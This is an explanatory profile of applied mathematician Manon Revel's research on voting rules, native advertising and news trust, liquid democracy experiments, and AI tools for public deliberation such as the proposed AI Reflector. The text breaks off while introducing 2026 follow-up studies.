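# Manon Revel on democratic deliberation and the collective governance of AI

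## Who is Manon Revel, and what does Revel study?

Manon Revel is an applied mathematician who studies how groups choose representatives, form judgements and govern technology. All of this work concerns how a group whose members disagree can be represented fairly and decide well. Revel has approached this question through proofs about voting, experiments in which people hand their vote to someone else, and essays in political philosophy. More recent studies concern artificial intelligence, both as an aid to public discussion and as something the public may want a say in. On a personal website, Revel defines governance as the art of accommodating views that may never be reconciled.

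### Career

Revel studied engineering and applied mathematics at École Centrale Paris, now CentraleSupélec, and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2017. Revel earned a master's degree in technology and policy there in 2019 and a PhD in social and engineering systems and statistics in 2023, with Ali Jadbabaie as adviser. During the last year of the PhD, Revel was also a fellow at the Ash Center, the Harvard Kennedy School's institute for democratic governance. Revel's CV lists political philosophy as the focus of that year.

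Revel then spent a postdoctoral year, 2023–24, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. According to the Center's *Manon Revel* page, Revel led its research programme on AI and democracy. In September 2024 Revel joined FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory.

Several biographies, including the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Manon Revel* page, still give Revel's post at Meta as the most recent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), a later source announcing a seminar on 20 November 2025, lists Revel as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. The seminar covered work Revel did while at Harvard and Meta, so the DeepMind post does not show who supported that work.

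### Counting votes and exchanging reasons

Revel's main field is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences or judgements into a group decision. An example shows why the method of combining them matters. Seven voters must pick one of three options. Four rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a.

Plurality voting counts only first choices and elects a with four votes. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, giving an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. Option a has 4 × 2 = 8 points. Option b has 4 points from the first group, 4 from the two voters who rank it first and 1 from the remaining voter, which makes 9. Option c has 4. The Borda count therefore elects b from the same rankings.

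Both results can be defended. Four of the seven voters rank a first, so a would beat b in a straight contest. But the other three rank a last, and nobody ranks b last. The Borda result also depends on c, even though c finishes far behind. With c off the ballot, the same voters elect a by 4 points to 3. The majority can also manipulate the rule. If two of the four pretend to prefer c to b, b falls to 7 points and a wins with 8.

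Social choice theorists also study questions that, unlike such preferences, have a correct answer, and ask how often a voting rule finds it. They start from a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. It assumes that each voter decides independently and picks the correct one of two answers with the same probability, called the voter's competence. If competence is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Three voters with a competence of 0.6 reach the correct majority verdict with probability 0.648, which is better than any one of them alone. If competence is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Three voters with a competence of 0.4 are right with probability 0.352.

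Revel's doctoral thesis, *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance* (2023), applied this mathematics to representative democracy. Revel begins by objecting that although one person, one vote makes citizens equal when they choose among candidates, it does not guarantee that the candidates came forward by a fair process, or that an ordinary citizen had a reasonable chance of being one of them. Revel adds that the founders of modern representative government designed it for small and restricted electorates; James Madison's plan had one representative for every thirty thousand citizens. Revel asks what representation would look like if every citizen had an equitable chance of holding office.

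It judges ways of selecting representatives along two dimensions. The epistemic dimension is the capacity to make good decisions, and the procedural dimension is the value of the selection process in itself, such as whether it includes people and treats them as equals. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a panel of experts may decide well but represent hardly anyone, while sortition (choosing representatives by lot) gives everybody the same chance but may select people who know little about the matter. Revel compares these two methods and proxy voting with liquid democracy, in which each person votes directly or passes the vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. Revel declines to name a best method, arguing that most selection rules have real benefits and also weaknesses that someone can exploit, and suggests combining bodies chosen in different ways so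 that they do not all fail in the same way. Four of the six main chapters are mathematical or experimental work done with collaborators or under their guidance.

Critics of the epistemic approach object that most political decisions have no right answer. Revel agrees, and does not present the model as a full account of democracy. Revel defends it more narrowly, arguing that most decisions rest partly on matters of fact, and that a simple model can isolate that part and yield results that intuition would miss. This seems a fair defence, but it limits what the model can show. A parliament can learn something about forecasting the effects of a carbon tax from a theorem about competence, but not how much today's taxpayers owe to people not yet born.

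For questions of that second sort, many political theorists look to deliberative democracy, the view that legitimate decisions depend on citizens exchanging and weighing reasons as well as on counting votes. Its best-known exponent is the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The example of the seven voters shows how this view differs from social choice theory. Plurality and Borda both take the seven rankings as given, while a deliberative democrat wants to know how the voters arrived at their rankings and whether they would keep them after listening to one another. If two of the four supporters of a came to prefer b, then b would have a majority of first choices and the two rules would agree. The thesis leaves aside what representatives do once chosen, including how they deliberate. Revel took that up later, and the Cooperative AI Foundation describes the resulting argument as one in which preferences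 are products of the setting where people form them rather than fixed data to be collected.

The later work also involves language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and can therefore summarise, answer questions and draft arguments. Revel and a co-author have proposed using them as AI Reflectors, which would help citizens deliberate by prompting and summarising their own thinking. Language models are also a subject of collective decisions, because developers train them towards some people's values and not others'. Revel has studied both that training and Meta's attempts to consult the public about it.

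### Advertisements that look like news

Revel's first research at MIT was about the press. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are competent, but voters need information, and they use it only if they trust the source. Revel asked whether online publishers were damaging that trust with their advertising.

Native advertisements are ads in the style of the news around them. Companies such as Taboola and Outbrain fill boxes at the foot of news articles with sponsored headlines, mixed with links to the publisher's own stories. The publisher and the company split the income from each click evenly. Revel's (2019) master's thesis, *The Effects of Native Advertisement on the U.S. News Industry*, found such boxes on 36 of the 50 leading news sites in August 2018. It also recounts that the online magazine Slate dropped them in 2016 because they conflicted with readers' trust, but had brought them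 back with a different supplier by 2018.

To find out what the ads contained, Revel combined headlines that other researchers had gathered from 500 sites in early 2016 with a new collection from 39 sites between November 2018 and February 2019. Paid workers labelled nearly 5,000 headlines from the first period and over 4,000 from the second, marking as clickbait any that seemed designed to make readers click, especially on content of dubious value. A Bayesian classifier then learned from these labels. For a headline with words w₁ to wₖ, it computes the ratio

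P(clickbait) × P(w₁ | clickbait) × … × P(wₖ | clickbait)
divided by
P(not clickbait) × P(w₁ | not clickbait) × … × P(wₖ | not clickbait).

The classifier labels a headline clickbait if the ratio is at least 5 and ordinary if it is below one fifth, and leaves the rest unlabelled. It treats words as independent, which they are not, but on labelled headlines not used in training it was right 92% of the time for 2016 and 95% for 2018.

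Revel reports that over 80% of the 1.4 million ad headlines collected were clickbait. Revel's master's thesis puts the share at 81% in 2016 and 83% in 2018 for ads from outside advertisers, and at 67% and 73% when the publishers' own links are included. "Clickbait" here describes a headline's style, not the quality of the linked page. The word "you" appeared seven and a half times as often in clickbait headlines as in others. The headline "10 Signs of Bipolar Disorder" did not count as clickbait. About one in nine ads from outside advertisers was political.

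Revel ran two randomised experiments with Adam Berinsky, Dean Eckles, Ali Jadbabaie and Amir Tohidi to test how the ads affect an article's credibility. In the first, 4,767 Americans each read four articles, one each from CNN, Fox News, The Atlantic and the Sacramento Bee. Two of the articles, picked at random, had no ads, and the other two were randomly assigned either a mixture of ads or political ads. After each article, the readers rated how trustworthy, false, credible, biased and informative it was on a five-point scale.

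Across all four publishers combined, the ads had no detectable effect on the average trustworthiness rating, which changed by 0.004. The results appeared to differ more between individual publishers.

| Publisher | Respondents who knew it | Change in "trustworthy" rating with ads | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88% | +0.018 | 0.507 |
| Fox News | 88% | +0.005 | 0.856 |
| The Atlantic | 40% | −0.069 | 0.027 |
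| Sacramento Bee | 22% | +0.075 | 0.009 |

The p-value is the share of random reshuffles of the "ads" and "no ads" labels that produce a difference at least this large. By that test, the ads hurt The Atlantic and, surprisingly, helped the Sacramento Bee, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average. Revel suggests that the boxes are now so common that carrying them makes an unfamiliar site look more established. This fits the finding that the Bee's gain came from readers who had not known the paper, while The Atlantic's loss came from readers who had known the magazine.

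The changes are small, about what would result if one reader in fourteen moved one step along the scale. Four publishers and five questions make twenty tests, and none of the full-sample results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that number. Among readers who passed an attention check, the effect on whether they called the Bee's article false does remain significant after the same correction. More seriously, each publisher contributed only one article, so an effect of the ads on The Atlantic can't be distinguished from an effect on one story about grocery shopping.

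The second experiment dealt with this last problem. The team preregistered its analysis, recruited 5,040 people and used hundreds of combinations of ads, articles and publishers. This time, Revel reports, clickbait ads substantially reduced the perceived credibility of the articles, and political ads reduced it less. According to a 2020 MIT News profile, *Understanding how people make sense of information in the information age*, the harm fell mainly on outlets that between a quarter and a half of readers recognised, while CNN and Fox News were unaffected. The Atlantic's 40% in the first experiment falls within that range. Plausibly, most people have already made up their minds about CNN and Fox News, and a few bad headlines at the foot of the page do not change them.

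Amazeen and Muddiman found a broader effect in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust*. In their experiment, native advertising lowered readers' opinions of both established and online-only publishers, especially the online-only ones. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of no harm to the biggest publishers, but the two teams used different publishers and ads, and their results point in the same direction for most outlets.

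These results all come from surveys taken just after people saw a page once. Someone who rates an article slightly lower may still read the paper every morning, and someone who sees the same boxes daily may stop noticing them or slowly come to think less of the paper. Some evidence suggests that the damage outlasts the page. Gold (2025) reports later research by Michelle Amazeen, a co-author of that experiment, in which people trusted an outlet's ordinary reporting less after seeing its native ads. Before giving up the ad income, a publisher would need to know whether people also read the outlet less. Revel's master's thesis proposed testing this with a publisher that would show the ads to only some of its readers over a long period.

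## Who should decide on behalf of everyone else?

Voters who know little about a question often know somebody who understands it. Liquid democracy lets them delegate their votes to that person, who can delegate them again. If Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes. People can pick a different delegate for each issue, so supporters hope that votes will go to whoever is best informed about it.

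The main danger is that a few people accumulate many delegated votes. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), which Revel co-wrote, gives the example of Germany's Pirate Party, which adopted a liquid voting platform in 2010. A linguistics professor received so many delegations that the professor's vote, in Der Spiegel's words, "was like a decree".

Such a concentration of votes can also make the group worse at finding the right answer. If 101 voters decide independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one person with a 70% chance of being right, the group's accuracy falls to 70%, even though everyone chose a delegate more competent than themselves. If the votes were split nearly equally among eleven such delegates deciding independently, the group would be right 92% of the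 time, and with 51 it would be right 99.9% of the time. Delegation therefore improves accuracy only if the gain from having better voters outweighs the loss from having fewer independent ones.

### An impossibility result and a reply

Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia formalized this worry in a theorem. In their model, voters in a social network choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter considers only people nearby in the network and can delegate only to someone strictly more competent. The gain from delegation is the probability that the liquid vote is correct minus the probability that a direct vote is correct.

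A delegation rule has "positive gain" if this difference is above zero in at least some cases. It satisfies "do no harm" if any loss becomes negligible in large groups. That is, for every ε > 0, the gain is at least −ε once the group is large enough. A rule under which nobody delegates does no harm but gains nothing. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proved that no rule of this local kind has both properties.

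In a village where everyone knows the doctor and hardly anyone else, each villager sensibly delegates their vote to the doctor, unable to see that all the others are doing the same. In networks like this, a handful of people can hold most of the votes however large the population becomes. The risk that they are wrong then never disappears, while a direct vote would be almost certain to reach the right decision. The three also showed that limiting how many votes one person may hold solves the problem, but somebody would have to monitor and enforce the limit.

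Procaccia is also an author of the reply. Berinsky and colleagues asked how likely such pile-ups are when people delegate somewhat at random and can choose anyone in the electorate. They describe behaviour by a model M = (q, φ). The function q gives the probability q(pᵢ) that a voter i with competence pᵢ delegates. The function φ gives the weight φ(pᵢ, pⱼ) that this voter puts on each other person j. A voter who delegates picks person j with probability

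φ(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σₖ φ(pᵢ, pₖ),

where the sum runs over everyone except i. Voters need not know anybody's competence, because φ only describes whom they tend to choose. The model pessimistically treats all votes caught in a circle of delegations as wrong.

Two conditions are enough for such a model to do no harm in a large electorate, with probability approaching 1:

- The largest number of votes held by one person grows more slowly than the population, so that this person's share shrinks towards zero.
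- Delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least some fixed amount, however large the population is.

The first condition limits the role of luck. With n votes, the variance in the number of correct votes is at most n/4 times the largest number of votes any one person holds. If nobody in an electorate of a million holds more than 1,000 votes, the standard deviation is at most 1.6% of the total. As the population grows, this fluctuation becomes too small to cancel the rise in competence that the second condition guarantees. Positive gain also requires a case where delegation raises average competence from below one half to above it. In that case, a large group will almost surely be wrong if it votes directly and right if it uses liquid voting.

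The team proved that three patterns of delegation meet these requirements, whatever continuous distribution the competences come from.

| Pattern | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Growth of the largest holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone with the same probability | Anyone more competent, with equal chances | At most a power of n below 1 |
| Confidence-based | Less competent voters more often | Anyone, with equal chances | At most in proportion to log n |
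| General continuous | Everyone with the same probability | Anyone, but more competent people more often | At most in proportion to log n |

The upward pattern seems the most likely to fail, since votes are delegated only to more competent voters. The proof adds voters one at a time, from most to least competent. Each newcomer either keeps their vote and starts a new group, or joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size. Large groups therefore attract more members, but new ones keep forming. If each voter in an electorate of a million delegates with probability one half, the most competent voter ends up with about 1,100 votes on average.

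Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia also assumed that people delegate upwards, but in their model the network determines who can receive votes, whereas in the reply the villagers spread their delegations over everyone more competent than themselves. Berinsky and colleagues can extend their results to networks in which each person's contacts are a random sample of the population, but leave open whether the results hold for other networks. The theorem and the reply are therefore compatible, and a real platform's safety depends on how evenly attention is spread among its users. The case of the Pirate Party's professor suggests that attention can be spread very unevenly.

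### Does delegation find better answers in practice?

To see how people actually delegate, the team ran six experiments in 2022 with a total of 168 people. The groups had between 14 and 50 members, most of whom knew one another at least slightly, such as colleagues at a company workshop or students in a class. Five groups completed four tasks each, and the sixth completed twelve. Each task had eight yes-or-no questions on one topic, for instance recognising landmarks or predicting football results.

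Participants read a description of the topic, then either answered the questions or named someone in the group to answer for them. At the end, those who had delegated also answered the questions they had skipped, so the researchers could compare each liquid vote with the direct vote the same people would have produced. The abstract gives totals of 62 delegation graphs (maps of who delegated to whom on one task) and over 11,000 votes. The main text has 32 graphs, which matches the total for these groups and tasks, so the larger totals may include a pilot study with another 101 people.

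Participants delegated a little under half the time, ranging from 22% for recognising flags to 80% for predicting basketball results. Less competent people delegated more often, though the correlation was weak (−0.17). Revel reports in the doctoral thesis that the most competent 17% received 31% of the delegations. The least competent 16% received 16%, about what random choice would have given them. People were apparently better at spotting experts than at avoiding those who knew least. Votes were rarely concentrated in a few hands, but at one academic conference one participant held more than half of them on a task about the Wimbledon tennis tournament.

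Delegation raised the average competence behind the votes by 3 percentage points, a statistically clear result. Liquid voting was also correct about 3 points more often than direct voting, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.23). With a standard error of 2.5 points, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy made these groups collectively more intelligent. That seems too strong, since the figures support only the claim that delegation did no visible harm.

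Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, although they begin with a theorem that favours delegation. In their model, a finite group contains known experts and at least two other voters, whose competence (their chance of being right) can be anywhere between one half and the experts' level. Some amount of delegation can always beat a majority vote by everyone, but the best amount is small. In a group of five with one expert who is right 70% of the time, the others should delegate only if their own competence is below about 54%, so roughly a fifth of them delegate. The group is then right 73.1% of the time, against 71.7% if everyone votes and 70% if everyone delegates.

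In the first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, worked in groups of 5 or 15 to guess which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint and learned how likely it was to be true. In some rounds, non-experts could then either vote or delegate to an expert, while in others they could vote or abstain. They delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have according to the theory.

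Liquid voting did worse than voting by everyone in three of four comparisons, but none of the differences was significant. The two rules usually gave the same answer, which left few cases to compare. The researchers therefore resampled their participants to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and looked only at decisions on which the rules disagreed. Voting by everyone was right more often in 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of 5 and in 67% of those with groups of 15, which is modest evidence against delegation.

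The second experiment gave stronger evidence. In it, 550 people online watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether the few that moved together were going left or right. Nobody knew exactly how accurate they or the experts were, and the experts were the top fifth on recent rounds. Voting by everyone beat liquid voting at every group size, in 87% to 97% of the simulations. In the easier version, participants believed that the experts were right 71% of the time. The experts were actually right 63% of the time and everyone else 58%, so people gave up their votes for a much smaller advantage than they imagined.

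Abstention did better than delegation in both experiments. A person who abstains leaves the decision to everyone who still votes, so no single voter gains much power.

Differences in design may explain why the two teams reached different conclusions. Berinsky and colleagues let participants choose among people they knew, and anyone could receive votes. Mooers and colleagues had a computer assign each delegated vote at random to one of a few experts. In a group of five with one expert, two delegated votes were enough to give that expert a majority.

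The possible gains from delegation also differed. Someone who recognises one flag probably recognises many, and Berinsky and colleagues estimated an average competence of 0.88 in their top band and 0.43 in their bottom one. An expert with a competence of 0.7 has much less to offer a voter with 0.6. Delegation probably improves accuracy when knowledge is very unequal and people choose many different delegates, and reduces it when everyone turns to the same slightly better expert. An experiment could test this by varying these features one at a time.

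### How many experts should sit in a congress?

In liquid democracy, voters have to find the experts themselves. Revel, Tao Lin and Daniel Halpern asked how many members a congress should have if someone could instead identify the most competent citizens and seat them in it.

The best size for a congress is a fixed fraction of the population, so a country with twice as many people needs a congress twice as large. This holds even if the best experts are almost never wrong. In simulations where competences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best size is about a quarter of the population.

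A few brilliant people are not enough. For example, among 1,000 citizens with evenly spread competences, the best one is still wrong about once in a thousand decisions. The top 250 have an average competence of only about 0.875, but a majority of them is almost never wrong. Even the weakest of the 250, who is right about three-quarters of the time, adds independent information.

Real legislatures are far smaller than a quarter of the population, which in the United States would be more than 80 million representatives. Across 240 legislatures, Revel and co-authors found that size grows roughly as the population to the power 0.36, so doubling the population increases the number of seats by only about 28%. Revel calls it unrealistic and indefensible in an actual democracy to assume that anyone could pick out the best experts.

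The result also depends on experts making independent errors. Economists who trained on the same textbooks may all make the same mistakes, and adding more of them would help much less. The model leaves out salaries and the difficulty of holding a discussion among millions. It also assumes that the spread of competence stays the same as the population grows. If average competence instead falls towards one half quickly enough, a comparatively small congress of experts can beat a vote by everyone.

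### Choosing representatives when there is no correct answer

All these accuracy results assume a correct answer, which many political questions lack. Revel, then a doctoral student at an MIT institute, therefore also studied delegation on contentious questions among its members. Of the 263 listed members, 117 took part. They answered or delegated eleven questions about how to run the institute, ranging from the choice of caterers to whether the institute should offer an undergraduate degree.

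Most delegates represented only a few people, and participants tended to choose different delegates for different questions, as supporters of liquid democracy hope. No delegate held more than 22 votes. Revel sees little sign of concentrated power, but the results varied widely between questions. It took 30 people to control half the votes on whether the institute should found a journal, and only two on the topic of the next faculty retreat.

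A more common problem was that 80 delegations went to people who never took part, so those votes were lost. Revel also asks whether a delegate can legitimately represent people whose votes reached them through a chain of other people. Measuring accuracy can't settle that question, which is about who has the right to decide.

In the essay *How to Open Democratic Representation to the Future?*, Revel compares two ways of opening a parliament to ordinary citizens, sortition and proxy democracy. In a proxy democracy, anyone may choose to sit in the parliament, and everyone else nominates one or more of these volunteers. Each member's vote counts in proportion to the nominations they receive, and citizens can change their nominations at regular intervals. Revel argues that both systems do better than elections on inclusion and equality, but that each needs a different justification.

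Proxy democracy fits the familiar idea that representatives get their authority from the people who chose them. Nobody chose a representative picked by lot, so sortition needs another source of legitimacy. One possibility comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that a perfectly equal and inclusive selection would produce a body that mirrors the population.

That argument is harder to sustain when people can decline to serve. Suppose half a town is under 40, and 20% of the younger residents and 40% of the older ones accept when selected. Under-40s then fill only a third of the seats. Reserving half the seats for them corrects this, but gives each willing younger resident twice the chance of a willing older one. Compulsory service would keep everyone's chances equal and the group representative of the town, but it would force people into office. Revel sets out these options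 without choosing among them.

Revel later built a mathematical framework for such comparisons in *Selecting Representative Bodies*, written with Niclas Boehmer, Rachael Colley, Markus Brill, Piotr Faliszewski and Edith Elkind. It covers direct democracy, first-past-the-post elections, proxy voting, liquid democracy and sortition. The team proposed five axioms, or formal requirements, for judging these systems: proportionality, diversity, monotonicity, faithfulness and effectiveness.

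Even in their everyday senses, proportionality and diversity can conflict. If 80% of a population belongs to group A, 12% to B and 8% to C, the closest proportional division of five seats with equal votes gives A four seats, B one and C none. Giving every group a seat cuts A to three, or 60% of the votes. A lottery gives each group its proportional share on average, but any single draw has about a 66% chance of leaving out C.

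Proxy voting can avoid the conflict by seating all three groups and weighting their votes at 80, 12 and 8. But if most of group A nominates the same person, that person alone can outvote the rest of the body.

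## Can AI help a public work out what it wants?

Elections, lotteries and delegation all pick people to decide for everyone else, but they reveal little about what everyone else wants. Pollsters have tried to measure that since the 1930s, and developers now offer software and language models for the same purpose. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Yale University's Théophile Pénigaud compare these methods and propose one of their own. They argue that AI can help a public understand what it thinks, but that nobody should treat the output as a binding decision.

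By June 2025 the paper had a new title, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, and a more cautious abstract. The March abstract describes AI as a "discovery tool" for a public's shared views. The later one, which The Living Library reproduces, raises the question of how far such tools "might serve" that purpose. Both contain the same warning against binding decisions.

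### From opinion polls to language models

| Method | What people put in | How it is combined | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Quick answers to fixed questions | Counting, with extra weight for groups that respond less | A random sample thinks like the whole population |
| Deliberative poll | Answers to fixed questions, before and after discussion | Counting both sets of answers | Everyone else would change their minds as the sample did |
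| Polis, Community Notes, Remesh | Short statements, and votes on other people's statements | Software picks statements with support from different groups | Support across divides makes a statement representative |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions, then criticism of a draft | A language model drafts statements, and a voting rule picks one | A model can predict how each person would rank a statement |
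| Generative Social Choice | Written opinions | A language model writes several statements for different parts of the group | A model can predict how much each person would support a statement |

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls because ordinary polls record opinions on questions that people have hardly considered. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers questions about an issue, learns about it, discusses it in small groups and then answers again. The result describes what the public would think with time and information that most people never get. The organisers of both kinds of poll write the questions, so they decide which answers are possible.

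Polis, launched in 2014 and used in Taiwan to gather views on regulating Uber, lets participants write their own statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The votes fill a will matrix, a table that records or predicts how much each person supports each statement. Polis compresses each person's row into a few numbers and groups people whose numbers are similar.

Most cells in such a table are empty because nobody votes on everything. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, fills the gaps with predictions. It reports an accuracy of 75 to 80%, which would mean that at least one predicted vote in five is wrong.

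All three platforms favour bridging, which means selecting statements supported by people who otherwise disagree. Revel and Pénigaud give an example where 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support statement A, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support statement B. A simple bridging rule scores each statement by its support in the group that supports it less, so B wins by 30 to 10. If the parties are equally large, 45% of all people support A and 32.5% support B. Bridging therefore gives up some overall support to get support from both sides.

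X's Community Notes, where users write fact-checks on posts and rate each other's notes, does this without asking anyone's party. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a constant, iᵤ is how generously the user rates notes in general, fᵤ × fₙ is how well the note's slant fits the user's viewpoint, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness score. Suppose μ is 0.3, every iᵤ is 0, and each user's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. A partisan note with iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.4 has a predicted rating of 0.9 from +1 users and 0.1 from −1 users. A neutral note with iₙ = 0.4 and fₙ = 0 has a predicted rating of 0.7 from both. If three-quarters of users are +1, both notes average 0.7, but the neutral note's helpfulness score is twice as high.

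However, bridging can select a statement that almost nobody supports. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Democrats who all agree with each other and 100 Republicans who do too. One Democrat and one Republican also agree on something that interests nobody else. The parties' own statements have no support on the other side, so they score 0, while the pair's statement scores 1%. The rule would then present the pair's statement as common ground, even though 198 of the 200 people don't support it. Requiring a minimum level of overall support would rule out this extreme case, but not milder ones.

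The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, writes new statements instead of choosing among those that participants wrote. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion, and a language model drafts possible group statements. A reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score texts) predicts how each member would rank the drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes two rounds of voting. In the first, the machine uses the predicted rankings to pick one of 16 drafts. It does this four times, and the members themselves then rank the four winners. Both rounds use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs and elects any draft that beats all the others. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine repeats the process using their criticisms.

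Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants. Most participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and they often moved towards a shared position afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements, so a large minority did not.

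Generative Social Choice, by Sara Fish and colleagues, describes a procedure for producing a set of statements that represent a group. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. A language model writes a statement meant to please the 20th most satisfied person as much as possible. The procedure then sets aside the 20 people predicted to like it most and repeats the process with the other 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a form of justified representation, which guarantees that a large enough group with a shared preference gets at least some representation. In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

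### What an AI Reflector would do

Fish and colleagues also found that participants liked statements taken straight from a language model about as much as those from the full procedure. Revel and Pénigaud therefore ask what the simplest useful tool would look like. Their answer, the AI Reflector, has two steps:

1. Each person privately answers an open question in their own words. A language model prompts them to reflect on the answer, and may offer facts, personal testimonies or counterarguments.
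2. A language model summarises everyone's considered answers, including where people agree, where their differences are irreconcilable, and the reasons and emotions behind their views.

Suppose a town asks its residents what to do about traffic on the high street. One writes that cars must stay and, when an AI model asks why, explains that a disabled parent can't walk from the car park. A yes-or-no poll would have recorded only a vote against banning cars. A summary of the residents' answers might report that supporters and opponents of a ban both want disabled people to be able to reach the shops, but disagree about whether drivers should have priority over cyclists.

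An AI Reflector could work without a will matrix, which holds a number for each person and statement. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that such numbers can represent all the experiences, beliefs and emotions in a debate. But a will matrix at least lets someone check why a method chose a particular statement. They rate the Habermas Machine and Generative Social Choice as somewhat interpretable and AI Reflectors as not interpretable.

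The same comparison lists AI Reflectors as the only method with no framing. This seems too generous, since a model that chooses which counterargument to raise also influences what people think about. Revel and Pénigaud worry that people may give in to an AI's objections or rely on it too much. They suggest that professional facilitators, who know how to spot pressure in a conversation, help evaluate the tool in experiments.

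They also cite evidence that language models have political biases, but say it is unknown whether models that show bias when answering questions also do so when summarising. One proposed test is to give a model lopsided sets of opinions and check whether its summaries exaggerate the majority.

Scale is another open problem. The Habermas Machine worked with groups of about five. Generative Social Choice handled 100 people, but only by splitting them into batches of at most 20. Nobody had shown that a model could give equal attention to thousands of answers.

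### Why should the summary not be binding?

Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will does not exist independently of the procedure for finding it. They use the seven voters from the beginning of this account, whose rankings give one winner under plurality and another under the Borda count. People may also vote differently in a secret ballot, which protects them from pressure, than in a public one, which makes them answerable for their choice, and neither result is more truly their will.

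A poll, an election or an AI summary is therefore at best what the two call a "reasonable representation". Such a representation responds to real changes in opinion and helps people interpret themselves, but it can be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing a route. Anyone who could claim to know exactly what the people want might silence opponents in the people's name.

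The paper places AI Reflectors in a division of labour described by Habermas. Citizens discover problems and reasons in cafés, unions and newspapers, where they don't have to decide anything. Parliaments and courts then make decisions and justify them to the public. An AI Reflector would help citizens discover problems and reasons, and institutions would still make the decisions.

But voting is also an imperfect procedure, so why not replace it with one that captures people's views in more detail? Revel and Pénigaud raise this objection themselves. It shows that the indeterminacy of the collective will can't be enough to rule out binding AI decisions, because it applies to elections as well. They need some further difference between voting and AI, and they offer four:

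- **Interpretability:** Everyone can understand a rule that gives each person one vote, and knows that others understand it too. Nobody can follow how a language model combines thousands of paragraphs, and people can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand.
- **Equal control:** Citizens can't verify that the model treated all contributions equally.
- **Accountability:** Officials are moral agents who must answer for their decisions. A language model can generate a plausible justification for almost anything, but has no coherent position to defend and bears no liability.
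- **Blind deference:** Citizens authorise leaders conditionally. If they believed that a superintelligent machine knew best, nobody would seem qualified to challenge it.

The interpretability argument is weaker than it looks, because many voters couldn't explain how their country converts votes into seats, and better tools might make language models easier to inspect. Rival parties can, however, recount ballots and get the same total. A parliament could also restore accountability by adopting an AI summary and taking responsibility for it, but then the parliament would be making the decision. Revel and Pénigaud would accept that, since they want the output to be "bending rather than binding". Their point about deference is the hardest to answer with better technology, because people would be more inclined to defer to a better machine.

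Even a summary without legal force could do harm. Leaders might use it to justify something they had already decided, or hackers might steer it towards their own agenda. The two authors acknowledge both dangers.

### The comparison with citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens, usually chosen by stratified lot, that studies an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. Like an AI Reflector, it informs decisions made elsewhere, so it is a fairer comparison than an election. Revel and Pénigaud note that typically only 8 to 13% of those invited to an assembly accept, and that an assembly can last up to nine months. Anyone could take part in an AI Reflector, in any language, and confident speakers would not dominate. People would also be under less pressure to conform because they would answer privately.

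Assemblies are clearly better for collective agency than computer summaries of people's separate answers. Assembly members get to know one another, form a group and take responsibility for what they propose. People who submit their answers separately never form a group that could defend the summary.

Revel and Pénigaud think AI Reflectors might be more independent than assemblies, whose sponsors choose the experts, set the priorities and frame the question. But someone also has to choose a Reflector's language model, write its instructions and pay for it. An online tool open to everybody could be unrepresentative if it mostly attracts people who like politics or computers, whereas an assembly can reserve places for groups that rarely volunteer.

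*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The people most worried about AI might therefore contribute least to an AI Reflector.

### What have later studies found?

Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool but report no trial of it. The studies that followed in 2026 tested related uses of language models, with mixed results.

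In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 people in groups of three and had them divide a budget between charities. Each group had three five-minute discussions, and $7,200 of real donations depended on the results. One of the two experiments compared three language models as facilitators. The other, with 675 participants, compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator.

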